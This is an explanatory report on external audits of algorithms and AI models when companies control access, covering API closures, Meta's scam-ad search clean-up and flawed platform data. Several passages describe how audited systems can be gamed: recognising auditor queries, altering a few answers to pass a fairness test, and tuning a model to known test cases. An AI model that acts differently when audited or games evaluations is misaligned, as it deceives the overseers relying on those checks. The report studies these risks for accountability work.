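# Can external audits be trusted when the audited company controls access?

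## What is an external audit, and what does the company control?

In an external audit, people outside a company examine one of its systems against a stated claim or standard. The system may be the algorithm that ranks posts on a social network, software that screens job applicants, or a large language model. Regulators, academics, journalists, non-profit groups and specialist firms all conduct these audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls among their consequences.

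In most industries, auditors are allowed to see things the company keeps confidential, such as a factory floor or a set of accounts. Auditors of algorithms often have no such right. They usually reach the system through a channel the company supplies: an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), a research portal, an ordinary account, or supervised work on the company's premises. The company can close this channel, alter what comes through it, or monitor who uses it.

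Suppose a company sells a hiring model that reads a job application and answers "invite" or "reject". The company claims that the model's invitation rates for men and women differ by no more than ten percentage points. An auditor prepares 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, sends them through the company's API and subtracts one invitation rate from the other to get the demographic parity gap. If the gap exceeds ten points, the model fails. The auditor needs a specific claim like this one to test, because asking only whether the model "is biased" can't produce a verdict that anyone can act on. But the auditor knows the model only through those 400 answers, which the company sent.

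### Who counts as external

A company's testing of its own model is called internal testing or a first-party audit. An assessment that the company commissions and pays for falls between internal testing and an external audit, and has no settled name in the literature. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls auditors "external" if the company hires them and "third-party" if it does not. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls audits by hired contractors "second-party". Raji and colleagues count oversight as external only if the people doing it have no employment or contract tie to the company.

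Who picks the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope and who decides on publication matter more than what the audit is called. Raji and colleagues conclude that when the company does all of this, an outsider's audit may be indistinguishable in practice from a self-assessment. Two of their cases come from hiring software. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single candidate assessment and did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped to frame the questions that its auditors would ask. Payment alone can affect results. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common fund than when the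 inspected firm paid them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) starts from the extreme case, in which the auditor colludes with the platform and no improvement to the access channel helps.

An auditor's independence is separate from its access to the system, as *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) explains. A certification body can be independent and still read internal files, while an independent journalist may see only what any customer sees. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an audit is external only if the auditor has formal access to the system. That definition would exclude much of the best-known work by journalists and academics. It would also exclude the studies that can serve as a second source, meaning evidence of how the system behaves that does not come through the company's audit channel.

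### How auditors get in

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by depth. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, as in the hiring example. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability the model gives each answer. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it processes an input, and can also train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

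How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, accepted in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to check for unlawful discrimination, while estimating the damage a stolen language model could do may require far more. Casper and colleagues are warier of black-box tests. A model can pass a simple statistical test and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. A black-box auditor also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, so in the hiring audit, a biased model would look fair if a filter corrected its answers. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators of the leading AI models had only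 black-box access at the end of 2025.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes six methods:

- In a code audit, the auditor reads the program itself or a plain-English account of its steps.
- In an API audit, the auditor's software requests data through an interface that the company defines.
- In a scraping audit, software copies what the platform's web pages display.
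- In a sock-puppet audit, the researcher runs accounts made to look like ordinary users.
- In a crowd-sourced audit, real users donate a record of what the platform showed them, often through a browser extension.
- In a user survey, the auditor asks people what they saw.

The company's control decreases roughly in that order, but the evidence also becomes less precise. Survey answers depend on memory, a sock puppet only approximates a person, and a harmless change of page layout can break a scraper. API data is cleaner, but the company decides what the API offers, and each user must present a key that identifies them. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that an API may not return what the website shows. This risk is greater with an audit API, which a company sets up for auditors or researchers and keeps separate from what users see, because nobody else would notice if its data were different.

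### Five powers and five guarantees

Control of the channel gives a company five distinct powers over an audit. Each calls for its own guarantee.

| What the company can do | In the hiring audit | Guarantee that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or withdraw access | The API key stops working after 150 applications | Continuity: access lasts until the auditor has finished |
| Return wrong or altered data | The API reports "invite" for women whom the model rejected | Accuracy: the auditor gets complete data and the same answers as users |
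| Recognise the auditor | The key, or the style of the 400 applications, gives the test away | Non-detectability: the company cannot tell audit queries from ordinary ones |
| Change the system during or after the test | A new version goes live the day after the last query | Stability: the system stays fixed, or the company reports every change |
| Punish the auditor or restrict publication | The contract lets the company strike the gap out of the report | Legal and editorial protection: the auditor can test in good faith and publish the result |

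Companies that deny auditors access rarely refuse outright. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which companies repeatedly delayed promised data or never delivered required data. Raji and colleagues also identify paywalls and prohibitive terms of service as barriers.

A company may need to change only a few answers to pass an audit. In the hiring audit, each changed answer moves one group's invitation rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so a company with a true gap of 11 points can reach the permitted 10 by changing two of the 400 answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company must change at least (true gap − permitted gap) × (size of the smaller group) answers, rounded up. A true gap of 20 points would take 20 changes. If only 50 of the 400 applicants were women, it would take five,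 so an unbalanced sample makes cheating easier.

A company can skew an outside check if it knows which searches will be run, even if it doesn't know who is running them. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), describes how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its Ad Library, a public database of ads, for scams. According to internal documents, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in other markets. A Meta spokesman replied that removing scam ads is not misleading, since the company deletes them from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point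 about the deleted ads, and removing them helped some users. But the regulators were using a few searches as a sample of the whole platform, and once Meta had cleaned up those searches, the results were no longer good evidence about the rest.

Inspectors in other fields also know that organizations can behave differently while being inspected. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards as cleaner during inspection periods.

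Changes to the system can be innocent or even welcome. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis software, found that accuracy varied with skin colour and gender. The Ada Lovelace Institute records that when researchers repeated the audit a year later, the companies had all released new versions with smaller disparities, so the original figures no longer described the products. Changes during a study do more harm, because the researcher may not know of them. Godinot and colleagues cite research on political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

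A company can punish researchers before they have anything to publish. Raji and colleagues describe two cases: Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers ads, and Instagram made legal threats against the German group AlgorithmWatch. NTIA names copyright claims, breach of contract and bypassing technical controls as the main legal risks to researchers. When auditors work by agreement with the company, the contract may give it the right to review or redact their report.

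These powers can reinforce one another. Non-detectability helps secure accuracy, because a company that cannot recognise the auditor can only alter its answers by altering them for every customer, which more or less changes the product. Non-detectability does not help secure continuity or publication.

### Manipulation, error and neglect

Suppose the auditor of the hiring model finds a gap of nine points, while customers' own records suggest fifteen. The company may have filtered the audit traffic. An engineer may also have forgotten to update the audit API, so that it still runs last month's model, or nobody may have been responsible for the API at all. The 400 answers look the same in each case, and the audit is equally wrong.

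Honest error, deceit and neglect need different remedies. Good documentation, a log of changes and a named person who corrects mistakes will deal with honest error. They do little against deceit, because a deceptive company writes the documentation itself. Deceit calls for queries the company cannot recognize as an auditor's, a second source of data, and penalties heavy enough to deter it. Deadlines and fines can reduce neglect, but it is the hardest of the three to identify from outside. Social scientists who worked with Facebook received late replies, incomplete data and no proper explanation of the variables, and Raji and colleagues report that this made the data release indecipherable. Facebook could have been obstructing the research or just giving it low priority.

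Companies can have a motive to deceive auditors. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that making a model fair can worsen its performance for advantaged groups, while the pressure to be fair comes from outside, through law and public image. A platform therefore only has to appear fair, which gives it an incentive for fairwashing, the practice of showing auditors a compliant version of a system while users get another. Intent is harder to prove. In the Japanese case, outsiders know what Meta's staff were trying to do only because Reuters obtained their memos. Brundage and colleagues use the distinction between error and deception to define four levels of assurance. They judge the top two not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

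### Why companies want control

Companies have real reasons to restrict access, and user privacy is the most familiar. In 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had collected it with a quiz app, using access that Facebook gave outside developers at the time. Platforms have since been able to cite the case when arguing against generous access for researchers. Open scraping carries a similar danger. Clearview AI built a face-recognition tool for police from photographs it scraped from social media. The hiring auditor also faces a privacy problem if the test uses real applicants' files.

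Secrecy also protects systems from abuse. Spammers who know how a platform filters posts can write around the filter, and applicants who know what the hiring model rewards can pad their CVs to match. AI companies also need to protect the model itself, which is a valuable asset. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, lists seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation. Even a competitor with only black-box access, who never sees the hiring model's weights, can send it enough applications to train an imitation on its answers. To the company, that traffic may look a lot like an audit.

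Raji and colleagues reject trade secrecy as a ground for refusing auditors, because every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential access. They recommend allowing controlled use of a system under set conditions without handing over the system itself, which others call structured access. The US standards institute NIST already tests face-recognition software this way, through a purpose-built interface. NTIA also sees APIs as a way to reduce the security risk, and wants researchers vetted and their access monitored.

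Some of these protections work against the guarantees. Vetting and personal API keys tell the company who the auditor is, which defeats non-detectability. A cap on queries slows down anyone trying to copy the model, but it also limits the auditor's sample size. A confidentiality clause that protects a trade secret can also keep a bad result from being published. At present, the company usually decides how to balance these concerns. But neither privacy nor security gives it a reason to alter its answers, or to sue an auditor who kept to the agreed conditions.

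## How have platforms closed or priced out research access?

Social media companies once let outsiders collect public posts in bulk, often for free. Facebook and Twitter ended most of that access between 2018 and 2024. Alexandra Boutopoulou calls the result a "post-API" environment in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). In August 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to default time limits for American teenagers as part of a legal settlement, subject to court approval. Boutopoulou asks who outside the company will be able to check whether such measures work.

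### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

On 4 April 2018, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced nine changes in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018), several of them effective that day. Until then, any app could read the posts and comments on any Page, the kind of profile that businesses, politicians and news outlets use. From that day, apps needed Facebook's approval for new access. Apps that worked with events lost access to guest lists. Apps that worked with groups lost access to member lists and could see who had written a post only if the writer agreed. Facebook also closed an older Instagram API and disabled searches by phone number or email address, because scrapers could have used those searches to copy most users' public profiles.

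The stated reason was privacy, and the evidence for it is strong. Facebook estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have improperly received information on up to 87 million people. But Schroepfer wrote about apps and their developers, and made no separate provision for research. A political scientist collecting comments from party Pages used the same API as a tool that scheduled posts for shops, and now had to meet the same requirement of providing "useful services to our community". Because researchers used the same API as other developers, their losses are also hard to count.

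### Two browser add-ons in 2021

Some researchers responded by running crowd-sourced audits through browser add-ons instead of using Facebook's APIs. Facebook stopped two of these projects in the summer of 2021 by enforcing or invoking its terms of service.

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts, apps and Pages of New York University's Ad Observatory and the people who ran it. The project's browser add-on collected political ads along with Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations. Mike Clark (2021) wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the company acted because the add-on scraped data, evaded Facebook's detection systems and gathered information about users who had not agreed to take part. Facebook had instead offered the researchers ad-targeting data from the 2020 US election on its own research platform. Clark called this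 the more comprehensive data set, but the researchers declined the offer, which would have made them rely on Facebook for evidence about the company.

Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. On 5 August, Samuel Levine, the agency's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the order required Facebook to close the accounts, as Facebook had by then acknowledged. The order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook therefore chose to close the accounts, and has to defend that choice on privacy grounds without relying on the order.

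Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, two of the researchers, disputed this argument in NYU Tandon's *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts*, writing that they collected identifying information only about advertisers. Both sides could be right, since an advertiser is also a Facebook user who never installed the add-on.

Edelson and McCoy also alleged that privacy was a pretext for suppressing inconvenient research. Gizmodo Australia reported the NYU team's claim that Facebook acted hours after learning they would study its role in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The timing suggests retaliation, but Facebook's objection was much older. By Clark's account, the company warned the team in summer 2020, before the add-on launched, and in October gave them 45 days to stop. It didn't act until eight months after that deadline, and Clark says it kept talking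 to the team in the meantime. The complaint about scraping is therefore well documented, but the claim that retaliation explains when Facebook enforced the rule remains an allegation.

AlgorithmWatch ran the second project. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed its add-on, which copied their Instagram feeds. The results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people when their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both findings. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated collection and violated European privacy law, because the volunteers' feeds contained other people's pictures. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and that anyone could check this in the published source code.

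According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter on the company's terms. AlgorithmWatch read this as a veiled threat to sue. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them", and said the company had looked for ways to continue the project without violating privacy. AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars, so on 13 July it ended the project and deleted its data. Its media partners kept anonymised copies.

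Facebook was able to end the Instagram study without blocking anything. AlgorithmWatch notes that the company can change its terms with 30 days' notice, so a method that complies today may violate them next month. An audit that runs through users' accounts still depends on the company's tolerance, even if it avoids the official API.

### Twitter's paywall

Twitter had been unusually generous with its data, which researchers used in thousands of papers. Its free academic API gave them about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times (2023). In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter emailed researchers to say it would end this access as part of an API overhaul.

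| Access | Posts a month | Price a month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic API, before the change | about 10 million | free |
| "Decahose", a live 10% sample of all tweets, before the change | about 1 billion | roughly $500 |
| Entry-level plan, 2023 | 10,000 | $100 |
| Top Enterprise plan, 2023 | about 200 million | $210,000 |
| Pay-per-use at its cap, 2026 | 3 million | $15,000 |

The Decahose and Enterprise figures come from a 2023 letter by a coalition of researchers, which Nieman Lab carried. According to the letter, the top plan cost about 400 times the old price and provided a fifth as many tweets, which implies an old price of roughly $500.

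For $100, a researcher could now get 10,000 posts, a thousandth of the former free allowance. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with one of the people who surveyed the damage to research, explains that this is too few for an audit to draw general conclusions about hate speech, because hate speech is a small share of all posts.

The survey came from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology companies. Before the new policy took effect, researchers had named over 250 projects that it would endanger. Among the projects that 167 respondents later described, more than 100 had been cancelled, halted or moved to another platform. Conference notes on snurb.info, apparently about the same survey, put the share at about 60%. This is the best count available for any of these closures, but the survey went to researchers whom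 the policy had affected, so 60% is not the loss rate for Twitter research as a whole.

Twitter's access restrictions hurt Botometer, a bot-detection tool from Indiana University that Musk had cited when arguing about the number of bots on the platform. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes researchers relying on old datasets, which can't show whether a detection method works on today's bots. Twitter had also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already held.

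The only reason Twitter's email gave was the overhaul. The price list is fair evidence that the company wanted to earn money from its data. Critics point to Musk's hostility to research, and X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the non-profit reported a rise in hate speech. But the lawsuit came five months after the announcement, so it is weak evidence of why the free API ended. About half of the survey's respondents said they worried about legal action.

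In February 2026 X began charging API users for each item, and Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that free access remains only for "for-good public utility apps". New developer terms in April replaced flat plans of $200 and $5,000 a month, according to Tam Kien Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). Duong quotes the new plan's intended uses, which include hobby projects and commercial prototypes but not research.

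X charges half a cent to read a post, so 10,000 posts cost $50, half the 2023 price. Small studies have become cheaper, but large ones have not, because X caps this plan at 3 million posts a month, less than a third of what academics once got for free. Anyone who needs more must buy an Enterprise plan. Terms may differ in Europe, where the European Commission accepted a plan from X on researchers' access in July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out.

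### CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library

CrowdTangle was a free tool for tracking how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016 and encouraged outsiders to use it, and tens of thousands of researchers, journalists and civil society groups did. Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* dates Facebook's change in attitude toward the tool to 2020, when a New York Times reporter built a Twitter bot that used CrowdTangle to list the top Facebook pages by engagement (likes, shares and comments). Right-wing commentators and outlets regularly led the list.

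Facebook executives correctly objected that engagement does not measure how many people see a post, since a few readers can leave many comments. That was a reason to add view counts to CrowdTangle, but in 2021 the company instead began publishing its own reports on widely viewed content.

Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, although lawmakers had asked for a delay. Meta said it wanted to "focus resources" on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta To Sunset Content-Monitoring Tool, Restrict Access To Reporters*. Its *CrowdTangle* notice described the new tool as a way to meet new regulatory requirements and Meta's own privacy standards. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said CrowdTangle "was built for a wholly different purpose" and gave a poor picture of Facebook.

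CrowdTangle's co-founder Brandon Silverman agrees with Clegg that it began as a tool for community organisers and then publishers. But Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that Facebook staff had trained academics to use it, so its origin explains little about why Meta closed it years later. Engadget infers from the sequence of events that Meta wanted to be rid of embarrassing charts. That is plausible, but four years passed between the bot and the closure, so there may be other explanations.

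The replacement holds more kinds of data but admits fewer people. Researchers can search public comments and sort posts by views. Meta has also widened its coverage. In January 2024, a personal Instagram account needed 50,000 followers or a verified badge to appear, and since November 2025 it has needed only 100 followers. But at the time of the closure, Engadget reported that only "several hundred" researchers had been approved. Clegg called the library "a very good-faith effort", according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024).

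Meta's terms, updated in April 2026, require applicants to belong to a university or a non-profit body with research as a primary purpose or core activity. That shuts out commercial newsrooms unless they find an eligible partner. In December 2025, Meta moved decisions on applications from the University of Michigan to CASD, a French centre for secure data access (Meta, 2025). Meta therefore doesn't choose individual researchers, but it still writes the eligibility rules.

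Researchers can view much more than they can download. They can download posts only from Facebook Pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes, and from Facebook profiles and Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. For example, a researcher could find and count the posts of a local politician with 5,000 followers and an unverified Instagram account, but couldn't download them. Anyone using the API has to analyse the data in a "clean room", a closed computing environment that raw data can't leave. Meta's clean room is free, while the University of Michigan's alternative has charged fees since January 2026, according to NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, a Brazilian assessment of platforms' data access.

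These rules protect people who posted publicly but never expected strangers to collect their posts. They also make findings harder to check, because a second team needs its own approval to see the same posts. Meta does not ask to see manuscripts before publication, which helps protect researchers' independence, but it does restrict what they can publish. When the Meta Content Library replaced CrowdTangle, its users could publish graphs and tables but no personal data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) objected that a journalist who found someone inciting violence could not name that person.

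Meta's closure of CrowdTangle ended some research, including the Observatory on Social Media's monthly ranking of Facebook's biggest spreaders of low-credibility news, which depended on CrowdTangle's search by web domain. The Observatory wrote on RIP CrowdTangle, a page of testimony from former users, that no workable alternative exists. GIJN's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026) reports that journalists were trying AI-powered tools to fill the gap.

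### TikTok, Reddit and YouTube

Many of the researchers who left Twitter planned to move to Reddit, TikTok or YouTube. All three offered some API access in 2023, though the CJR interview describes it as far less than Twitter's.

TikTok opened its research API to Europe in July 2023, as EU law began to require access for researchers. Non-academic researchers must work inside TikTok's computing environment. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that the company can monitor everything they do there, and that its employees check larger queries by hand before releasing the results.

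By 2026, the remaining obstacles at TikTok and Meta were mostly limits on use. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested both companies' research tools, met caps as low as about 1,000 requests a week, and found many posts missing. They also cite reports of approval delays of weeks or months across the large platforms, and of some companies asking to see drafts before publication.

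Reddit is the clearest example of AI developers affecting research access. In 2023 it began charging high prices for its API. According to Social Media Today, Reddit later added restrictions because companies were making money from language models trained on its posts, and it wanted a share. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist quoted by the University of Minnesota, agreed that some AI companies exploit the data but argued that researchers and students should still have free and easy access.

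Reddit says that it keeps access open for non-commercial research, and it has built a separate programme for it. At its first milestone the programme had "dozens of researchers", according to *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* by OpenMined, the non-profit that helps to run it. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires researchers, including those outside the programme, to get explicit permission before they use the API, and forbids them to mask how or why they are accessing data. The ban on masking is a sensible rule against covert scraping by AI companies, but it also rules out audits that Reddit cannot detect.

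### Why research rarely gets an exemption

Avoiding embarrassment seems to explain only some of these restrictions. A company with that motive would probably target critical research and leave the rest alone, which fits the Ad Observatory case fairly well. But Twitter's paywall also ended work on expressions of joy and connection, according to the researcher CJR interviewed. Facebook's 2018 changes affected scheduling tools as well as scholars, and Reddit wanted revenue from AI companies.

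Marwick's simpler explanation is that platforms gain nothing from letting researchers into their data, because the findings often bring bad publicity. A company that restricts access over privacy, cost or scraping therefore has little reason to exempt research, even if it isn't trying to silence anyone. Facebook could have made an exemption under the FTC order in 2021, and Twitter could have kept a free academic tier alongside its paid plans.

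A company's motive for cutting off access makes little practical difference to an auditor, since the study ends either way. It matters more to whoever might restore access, because a clean room can solve a privacy problem and a fee can solve a cost problem, but a company that dislikes the findings will have to be compelled. In the Ad Observatory case, the FTC corrected Facebook's account of the order within days. But Levine added in the letter that it was not the agency's role to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties, and did not ask the company to reinstate the researchers.

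## When access stayed open, was the data accurate?

Researchers who kept their access after the closures could still receive inaccurate data with no visible sign of error. Since 2021, several teams have checked data supplied by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, usually against another record of the same activity, and found large gaps. Most of these look like the result of technical faults or badly explained rules. The exception is scam ads in Japan, where internal documents show that Meta staff worked to improve what regulators would find.

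### Half of Facebook's American users

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg promoted a plan to give academics data on how people used posts and links on Facebook, so they could study misinformation. A research consortium called Social Science One was to pass the data on. Godinot and colleagues list the project among those for which a company repeatedly delayed promised data. The dataset that eventually arrived had 10 trillion cells. It covered every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017, with counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions by country, age, gender and political leaning.

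On 10 September 2021 Facebook disclosed a major error in the US data it had given researchers. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been using the data for two years. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who noticed that the data did not match Facebook's own published report on widely viewed content.

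Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how much the error mattered in an addendum to their paper *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The original paper, published weeks before the disclosure, examined a limit Facebook had documented, the minimum of 100 public shares. Fake news gets more public shares per view than other links, so a dataset of widely shared links contains too much of it. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in December 2018 in an independent panel run by the measurement firm Nielsen, but 10% in Facebook's dataset. After Facebook restored the missing users, the dataset's figure fell to 7%.

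The documented rule accounts for 4.5 points of the original 7.5-point gap, and the hidden error for 3. The rule had the larger effect, but researchers who knew about it could allow for it. Allen's team had done so by applying the same cutoff to the Nielsen panel, which gave 7%. The remaining 3 points were visible in their results before anyone recognised the error, but the difference could have had an innocent explanation, such as a different mix of phone and desktop use.

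Allen and colleagues describe the omission of half the users as accidental. The direction of the error supports this, because a company trying to mislead researchers would be unlikely to make itself look worse. The missing users clicked on less fake news than the others, so leaving them out made Facebook look worse than it was.

### An experiment on a changing feed

The 2020 US election studies went beyond sharing a dataset: Meta and outside academics ran experiments on consenting users. In one, some Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order for about three months around the election, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources and had no detectable effect on political polarisation. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's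 algorithm protects people from misinformation.

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that the algorithm had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to the feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. According to their analysis, these changes reduced the misinformation the control group saw. The experiment had therefore compared a chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and its result may not hold for the version people used before and afterwards.

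The researchers stood by their results, which describe the feed as it was during those months. Meta also said publicly in 2020 that it was taking emergency measures, so Godinot and colleagues' statement that the algorithm changed "without notice" is too strong if it means that nobody outside the company knew of any change. But readers of the study could not learn from that general announcement which algorithm the control group had used, or how much difference it made.

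Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study. The changes had another obvious purpose, and most people worried about election misinformation would have welcomed them. The measurements could all be correct, with no records falsified, and still describe a feed that existed for only a short time.

### TikTok's view counts

TikTok's research API reports each video's view, like, comment and share counts, which also appear on the public website. In *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two research teams separately compared the two sources using their own API accounts, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, all four API counts differed significantly from the website's in both samples.

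View counts were the least accurate data. The API regularly understated them by multiple orders of magnitude, so a video with a million views might appear to have a few thousand. One of the researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Why Platform Data Is Essential to Public Health Efforts in Tobacco Control* that the vast majority of videos were missing over 90% of their views. The API undercounted one video by more than 5 million views. Anyone relying on the API alone would have greatly underestimated young people's exposure to tobacco videos.

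The same fault affected research on the 2024 European Parliament elections. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* reports that the API undercounted views and shares for political parties' videos, apparently because it read from an outdated or incorrect database. By July 2024 the errors in a random sample were marginal, and the article advised researchers to consider collecting their election data again. *TikTok's Research API*, however, dates the apparent repair to September 2024.

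Delays in updating can't fully explain the inaccurate counts in TikTok's API. TikTok told researchers that accurate counts could take up to ten days to appear, but *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) found discrepancies in videos that were all more than a year old. In April 2024, Bai and Gu used the API to collect videos that 14 British and American comedians had posted between 2020 and 2022. The API's view counts were systematically lower than those they collected by hand, while its comment and share counts were higher. This pattern is hard to explain by an outdated database, which should make every count too low, or by an attempt by TikTok to make videos look less popular.

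None of these studies found evidence that the errors were deliberate, but there are signs of neglect. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* describes bug reports that the group sent through the official support page and by email on 21 October 2024. The group had received no reply when it published.

### Public videos that the API did not return

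A missing video is harder to notice than a wrong count, because the API simply returns a shorter list. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) requested 72,000 videos and received at most 65% of them. According to TikTok's documentation, deleted and private videos can take up places in a response without appearing in it, which could be an innocent explanation. The shortfall was also consistent with the rate at which posts disappear from other social networks. But the API gave no reason for each missing video, so a researcher could not tell a deleted video from one the API had failed to return.

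*TikTok's Research API*, mostly the work of the non-profit AI Forensics, examined whether the API left out public videos. The researchers requested about 260,000 videos listed in data that TikTok users had donated, and the API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. They then scraped TikTok's website to see which of the missing videos were still public, and repeated the API requests in different ways.

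| Outcome | Share of the 70,239 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The API returned the data on a later attempt | 18% | 12,400 |
| The video was no longer public | 36% | 25,000 |
| The video was public but the API did not return it | 46% | 32,000 |

The last group amounts to about one in eight of all the donated videos.

Many of the videos recovered later had been missing because of a bug. Researchers could request up to 100 videos at a time, and if one of them was no longer public, the API sometimes left out public videos from the same batch too. Requesting every video separately would have avoided this, but with a limit of 1,000 requests a day, checking each of the remaining 32,000 or so videos on two consecutive days would have taken about 64 days.

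Some of the public videos were missing because TikTok's API, under documented rules, leaves out videos from Canada and from creators under 18. Others fell into categories whose absence TikTok had not explained: almost 10,000 advertisements and 32 of TikTok's own videos, including one with over 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to the American bill to ban the app. The researchers couldn't explain the absence of about 21% of the 70,239 videos, though some of those may have featured minors.

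They also found 163 accounts that each had at least five videos in the sample, none of which the API would return. TikTok's data placed 90 of these accounts in Canada, and a manual search showed that several of the other 73 also belonged to Canadian creators. This looks more like a crude rule applied to poor location data than a decision to hide particular people.

For a second test, which did not rely on donated data, the researchers spent a week in May 2025 collecting the first 100 videos that TikTok's German feed showed each day to a visitor without an account. They then requested ten randomly chosen videos from each of 339 creators, excluding videos less than three days old. The API returned all ten for 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%. That last group included the British newspaper *The Sun*, which had 30 million followers.

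The researchers say they are not accusing TikTok of anything. They gave the company examples and an advance copy of the report, and its API team agreed to meet, but TikTok had not publicly explained the gaps when the report came out. Outsiders could not tell which omissions were deliberate policy and which were mistakes.

### Gaps created by the rules

Bekavac and Mayer compared what users see with what researchers can retrieve. They ran one sock-puppet account on Instagram from July to November 2024, around the US presidential election, and one on TikTok in January and February 2025, before the German election. Both accounts favoured political content. They recorded every post the feeds recommended, over 4,000 in total. Researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and about 50% of the Instagram posts through the platforms' official tools.

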